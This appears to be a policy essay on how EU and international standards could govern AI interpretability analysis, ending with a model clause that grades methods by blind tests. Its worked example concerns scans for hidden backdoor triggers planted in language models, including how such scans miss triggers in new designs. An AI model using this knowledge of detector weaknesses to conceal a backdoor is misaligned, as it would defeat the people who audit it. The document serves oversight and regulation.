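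EN 18286 took about a year to get from the start of its enquiry to citation. If the transparency standard takes as long, its enquiry must start by about now, December 2026, for it to be ready when the duties for credit scoring and recruitment begin in December 2027.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards with what they called an exceptional package of measures. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote. The committee would deal with any comments in the next version.

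One objection to the shortened procedure is that the committee could publish a draft without acting on the comments. For example, a researcher might point out during the enquiry that an attribution method recommended in the transparency draft gives plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The committee could still publish the draft unchanged, and the Commission might cite it before the next version appeared. National bodies would also lose their last chance to reject the text after seeing how the committee had dealt with the comments.

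CEN and CENELEC answer that the measure is temporary, that the working groups still see each draft before the enquiry, and that anyone can comment during it. They also consulted the organisations that represent workers, consumers and small firms in European standard-setting. One of these, the European Trade Union Confederation, was already unhappy with the ordinary procedure. In slides for a CEN and CENELEC event in January 2026, ETUC (2026) complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. ETUC cannot vote, and it cannot place an expert in each of the 34 national bodies that vote. It can issue a formal opinion on a draft, which it describes as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth".

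The shortcut has had less effect than either side might have expected. EN 18286 still went through a formal vote, and Danish Standards reported in July that a draft on computer vision would also go to a new vote once the committee had worked through the comments. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, but only one was available by late October.

### What existing documents require

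None of the main standards or guides makes a particular interpretability method compulsory. The draft on human oversight comes closest, with a clause called "Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools". The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) divides the clause into two parts, one on helping supervisors interpret a system's outputs and one on training material for them. The clause is about a page long, which is hardly enough for a procedure that would lead two analysts to the same result. A separate clause covers testing for automation bias, so providers would apparently be expected to check how people respond to outputs as well as what information they receive.

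The fullest treatment of methods is in ISO/IEC TS 6254, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2025. It describes approaches to explaining AI systems and matches them to what different people want an explanation for. "TS" stands for technical specification, a category ISO uses when a subject is still developing or experts cannot yet agree on a full standard. The document helps engineers choose a method but does not oblige anyone to use one. Germany's DIN SPEC 92001-3 is a similar guide to explainability. Its scope, quoted on the AI Standards Hub's *DIN SPEC 92001-3* (2023) page, states that it "is not a requirements specification".

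IEEE, the engineers' association, took another approach in its standard 7001, approved in 2021. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, such as users and accident investigators. At level 3 a user can ask the system for a brief explanation of what it has just done, and at level 4 the user can ask what it would do in a given situation. A buyer can require a level in a contract, and a tester can check that the function exists. Checking whether the explanations match what the system computed is much harder.

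The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published voluntary guidance on explaining AI systems. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) includes the principle that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output, which is close to faithfulness, but it sets no test or pass mark for this. In its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), NIST asks organisations to explain and validate their models, and in the accompanying playbook it suggests using models that are explainable by design where possible.

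The standards bodies may simply have been cautious, but their caution fits the evidence. Requiring a method would have meant choosing one, and researchers still disagree about what the popular methods measure.

### Method, performance, process or format

A standard can fix the method, the performance a method must reach, the process a company must follow, or the format of its report. Fixing the method makes filings easy to compare, but only if the standard fixes enough of the choices within it. In Mahale's study of circuits in GPT-2 small, fixing any one of seven choices still left at least 59 per cent of pairs of analyses in disagreement. A committee would therefore have to settle nearly every choice, down to the value that replaces a removed signal. Even then, agreement between analysts would not show that the settings were right.

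A standard that sets a performance level avoids this, because a provider may use any method that reaches it. The EU already sets performance levels for medical tests. Rules that the Commission adopted in 2022 require the maker of a first-line HIV test to try it on at least 400 samples known to contain HIV-1, the more common type of the virus. If the test detects all 400, its detection rate is above 99 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The requirement works because laboratories have other ways to establish who is infected. For hidden faults in language models, the only comparable samples are models in which somebody has planted a fault. For loan refusals, the regulator can rerun the credit model and count how many of the bank's counterfactuals are true.

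A process standard specifies what a company should consider and record. The draft on logging is a process standard that requires the provider to work out how traceable its system needs to be, and includes a table linking kinds of harm to extra duties. If the harm would be irreversible, for instance, the provider must keep the logs until somebody could identify the harm and attribute it. The same structure would suit interpretability, with more thorough analysis where a wrong decision is hard to undo. Process standards age slowly because they name no tools, but a company can follow every step and still learn nothing about its model.

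A reporting format is the least demanding kind of standard, and committees could write one now. Each filing could include the items on a standard disclosure form, every setting of the interpretability method, and the result of running the method on a network with random weights. ISO/IEC 12792, another standard from 2025, already lists general information to disclose about AI systems.

Experience in biology shows that a reporting format needs someone to check that the forms are complete and occasionally repeat the work. In 2001, biologists agreed on the minimum information that researchers should publish about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses* (Ioannidis et al., 2009) tried to reproduce the results of 18 articles from a leading journal that required authors to deposit their data.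 It reproduced two fully and six partly. The other ten could not be reproduced, mainly because data was missing.

### Guidelines written by researchers

Lan and colleagues cite the microarray rules as a model for interpretability research. In their June 2026 proposal, they point out that much of what researchers know about each other's work never reaches a journal. Someone might fail to repeat an experiment and mention it in a chat group or a forum thread that later disappears. They want an open platform to collect such results, along with critiques and partial findings, and to let people revise their assessment of a study at any time. They call this continuous reviewing and intend it to add to peer review rather than replace it.

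Guidelines would come from practices that had proved useful on the platform, and experts would check them. The platform would also track which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that when an experiment failed, readers could see which claims were in doubt. With such a record, the dispute over the network that combines reorderings might have been settled sooner.

The paper's examples of guidelines are still general. Analysts should run their method on random models, report cases where it failed, and use interventions to confirm that a component matters. For activation patching, they should try several sets of prompts and record how the outcome varies. This last guideline addresses Mahale's finding better than a rule that fixes one set of prompts, because it makes the disagreement visible.

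Lan and colleagues warn against using any of this as a checklist, since a study that passes a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. They want guidelines to be "Guides, not Doctrines", and they write that nobody should adopt or trust an audit system of this kind until people have tested and refined it in practice.

A regulator cannot follow this advice completely, because an official who has to accept or reject a filing needs criteria that the provider can know in advance, and these tend to turn into a checklist. The platform would be more useful as a source of evidence for whoever writes the criteria. The platform depends on researchers spending time checking other people's work, which earns them little credit, and companies might hold back failed replications of their own tools. A law could supply some of the missing incentive by paying for replications.

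### Ways to keep a standard current

Legislators have several devices for updating technical rules, and each has a record in other fields.

An undated reference in a law or standard cites another document without naming an edition, so the newest edition applies automatically. EU medicines law, for example, requires ingredients to meet the European Pharmacopoeia, a book of quality tests updated about three times a year. US federal agencies must name the edition when they cite an outside standard, and later revisions do not apply until the agency amends its rule. As a result, some US workplace safety rules have for decades cited standards from the 1960s.

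The logging draft contains the usual wording for both dated and undated references. For three related standards that were unfinished when the draft appeared, it has a dash where the year would go, which suggests that it will refer to particular editions. This makes updates slower but is safer, because revising one standard can't change the legal effect of another.

The AI Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the standards bodies deliver late or their standards are inadequate. Providers who follow them get the same presumption of conformity. The HIV rules are common specifications under a different law, so this approach works where there is a measurable target. In her inquiry into AI standards, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked whether the Commission would use common specifications to replace deficient standards and whether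 it had the expertise to review standards. If the Commission lacks the staff to judge a standard on interpretability, it would struggle to write one.

The simplest way to keep a standard current is to schedule reviews. ISO normally reviews a technical specification after three years and a full standard after five, and NIST plans a formal review of its framework by 2028. Signatories to the Code of Practice must assess their own safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and the experts who chaired the Code's drafting proposed reviewing it about every two years, with quicker updates in an emergency. Even two years is a long time in this field. The translation of activations into text dates from May 2026, so ISO's 2025 specification cannot cover it.

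The most elaborate precedent is the EU's system for industrial pollution. A Commission bureau in Seville runs a working group for each industry, with national officials, companies and environmental organisations. Plants report their emissions and the techniques they use. The group compares the figures and agrees on the "best available techniques" and the range of emissions plants achieve with them. After a committee of member states votes, the Commission adopts the conclusions as a binding decision. Authorities then have four years to update existing plants' permits and make sure the plants comply.

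The permit must normally keep emissions within the range, but the authority may not prescribe a particular technique. Although the reference document describes techniques in detail, the law requires only the result. The document also has a chapter on emerging techniques, so companies can see what may come next without having to adopt it. Both features would suit a standard for interpretability analysis.

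The EU's process for setting industrial emissions standards would be too slow for AI. The working group for large power plants began its review in 2011, the Commission published the conclusions in August 2017, and existing plants had until August 2021 to comply. In January 2021 an EU court annulled the decision because the Commission had applied the wrong voting rules, but left the conclusions in force while the Commission readopted them. The process also depends on a quantity everyone can measure the same way, such as milligrams of dust per cubic metre, and no such unit exists for how well a company understands its model.

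### What faster standards would cost

On 7 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the regulation would set clearer deadlines, make more use of outside specifications, and let companies rely on interim documents while a full standard is in progress. The Commission expects the average time to develop a standard to fall from six years to four. Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it.

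Interpretability research can change a lot in four years. A committee that started work on a standard for sparse autoencoders in early 2024 would publish it in early 2028, long after some leading researchers had moved on from the method. The interim documents may therefore help more than the shorter average development time.

But rapid change can force providers to repeat work. If the firm that sells the credit model begins its analysis in January and the accepted method changes in May, it may have to start again. A large company can manage this, but a firm with five customers may not be able to. A transition period solves most of the problem for new requirements. It helps less when an accepted method turns out to be wrong, because analyses that use the method would continue to give false assurance until the period ends.

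Democratic control is harder to reconcile with speed. The EU's highest court held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although no parliament votes on them. In 2024 it ruled that the public must have access to such standards, and the October proposal would make them free to read. The drafting remains less open. The Commission told the complainant in the Ombudsman's case that it could not publish the minutes of JTC 21's meetings because of data protection and copyright. In a later letter, the European Ombudsman accepted that the Commission had clarified much about its own role but wrote that important issues remained, especially transparency. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing the minutes would hardly slow the committee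 down.

Industry influence is a concern, but excluding industry would not work. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. Companies send people because they can pay for the time and because they have much of the knowledge. The people who know most about text translation work for the company that invented it, and that company would have to comply with a standard on it. The EESC's *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, an opinion from the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, recommends governing technical committees more clearly and checking how each request would affect fundamental rights before the work starts. A more direct safeguard would be to let companies propose methods but have outsiders test them.

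Requiring a method too early forces every provider to pay for it and may give false assurance about every model. Removing a bad method quickly does little harm to providers, as long as their earlier releases remain lawful. A good procedure would therefore take longer to add a method than to remove one.

### A model clause

The clause below is an illustration of such a procedure. No legislature has proposed it, and its numbers are only examples.

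1. Before release, the provider shall answer the questions that the schedule to this Act sets for its class of system.
2. An expert board shall publish a dated list that grades each method, for one question and one class of system, as required, reportable or experimental.
3. The provider shall run every required method, or another that has passed the same test. It shall state whether it ran each reportable method, and file all the results if it did. It need not mention experimental methods.
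4. The board may grade a method as required only after a blind test by three teams that are independent of its inventor and of each other. Each team must show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it detects more than 90 per cent of planted faults and wrongly flags fewer than 5 per cent of sound models. Any two teams must reach the same finding on at least 90 per cent of the models.
5. If an independent team following a registered plan fails to reproduce these results, the board shall lower the grade within 60 days, unless it finds an error in the team's work.
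6. A provider may rely for six months on the list in force when it began its analysis. A "required" grade lapses after two years unless the method passes a new test.

The schedule might require the bank's supplier to say which change to an application would have reversed a refusal, and a language-model developer to say whether a hidden trigger switches on harmful behaviour. Only a legislature could change these questions. The board would decide how they should be answered, using the error rates and agreement between analysts in the maturity checklist. Item 4 suits searches for faults, but for counterfactuals the board would need a simpler test, such as rerunning the credit model on the altered applications.

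Now suppose that an AI company invents a "trigger scan", which searches a language model's activations for signs of a hidden trigger.

| Month | What happens | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company reports that the scan found 18 of 20 triggers planted in its own models | Experimental |
| 8 | Two university teams find 33 of 40 triggers in models with public weights | Reportable |
| 18 | Three teams pass the blind test | Required from month 24 |
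| 29 | A fourth team tries the scan on models with a new design and finds 19 of 30 triggers | Required, under review |
| 31 | The board finds no error in the fourth team's work | Reportable |
| 36 | The company publishes a revised scan | Revised version: experimental |

The company's first result, 18 out of 20, shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the detection rate is at least about 72 per cent. The blind test in month 18 uses 46 models with a planted trigger and 93 without, the smallest numbers that allow each team one miss and one false alarm. One team finds all 46 triggers and the others find 45 each. Two of the teams raise one false alarm each. Any two teams therefore agree on at least 135 of the 139 models.

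The fourth team's result is very unlikely to be bad luck, because if the scan detected 90 per cent of the triggers in the new models, the chance of finding 19 or fewer out of 30 would be less than one in 10,000. The board has to act, and the scan loses its grade after seven months as a required method.

### Where the clause could break

In this example the scan was reportable or experimental for most of the three years, so the "required" grade had little effect. The clause helped most by making companies disclose whether they had used the scan and by producing independent figures on how well it worked. If methods keep changing this quickly, few will stay required for long, and a cheaper law that only requires reporting might achieve nearly as much.

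The blind test is also hard to pass, even for a good method. A method that detects 80 per cent of faults would pass with one team less than once in 2,000 attempts, so a weak method is unlikely to pass by luck. But a method that detects 95 per cent, well above the standard, would pass with one team only about a third of the time. If the three teams' results were independent, it would pass with all three only about once in 30 attempts. With 300 faulty models instead of 46, it would pass with each team about nine times in ten, but building that many at the size of the most advanced systems would be very expensive. The board would probably use smaller models, and then it could not be sure that the results held for the most advanced ones.

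The fourth team also found that the scan failed on models with a new design, though it perhaps still works on the old one. The board must therefore decide whether to keep requiring the scan for the old design. Keeping the requirement would let developers escape it by switching to the new design, while dropping it would give up a test that may still work on most existing models. The clause does not settle what happens to models released between months 24 and 31 after a clean scan. They remain lawful, but their developers should probably have to search them again.

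Item 5 is open to abuse, because a developer that dislikes a required method could pay for a careless replication and hope that it fails. The registered plan makes this harder, but the board would still need to read the plan closely, and 60 days is not long for that. The inventor of a method wants it to pass and may dispute every failure. Each method also needs at least five groups of specialists: its inventors, three test teams, and the people who plant the faults. Few such groups exist, and many of their members have worked for the companies concerned.

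In the EU, the board probably could not make the list binding alone, because the EU's courts limit how much discretion legislators can give an expert body. The Commission would have to adopt each change, as it does for industrial emissions. The Commission took three months to cite EN 18286 after the standard was adopted, even with no dispute about whether it worked. A contested demotion could easily take longer than the 60 days in the clause, and companies would have to keep running a test that everyone knew had failed. The statute could avoid this by automatically suspending the requirement once the board confirmed the failure and letting the Commission decide later whether to restore it.

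For some questions, the list might contain no required method, as would be the case now for hidden triggers in language models. A developer might take an empty list as permission not to answer, although item 1 still requires an answer. The schedule should therefore state that "we do not know" is an acceptable answer to such a question only if the developer also reports what it tried and how often the same methods had found planted faults.
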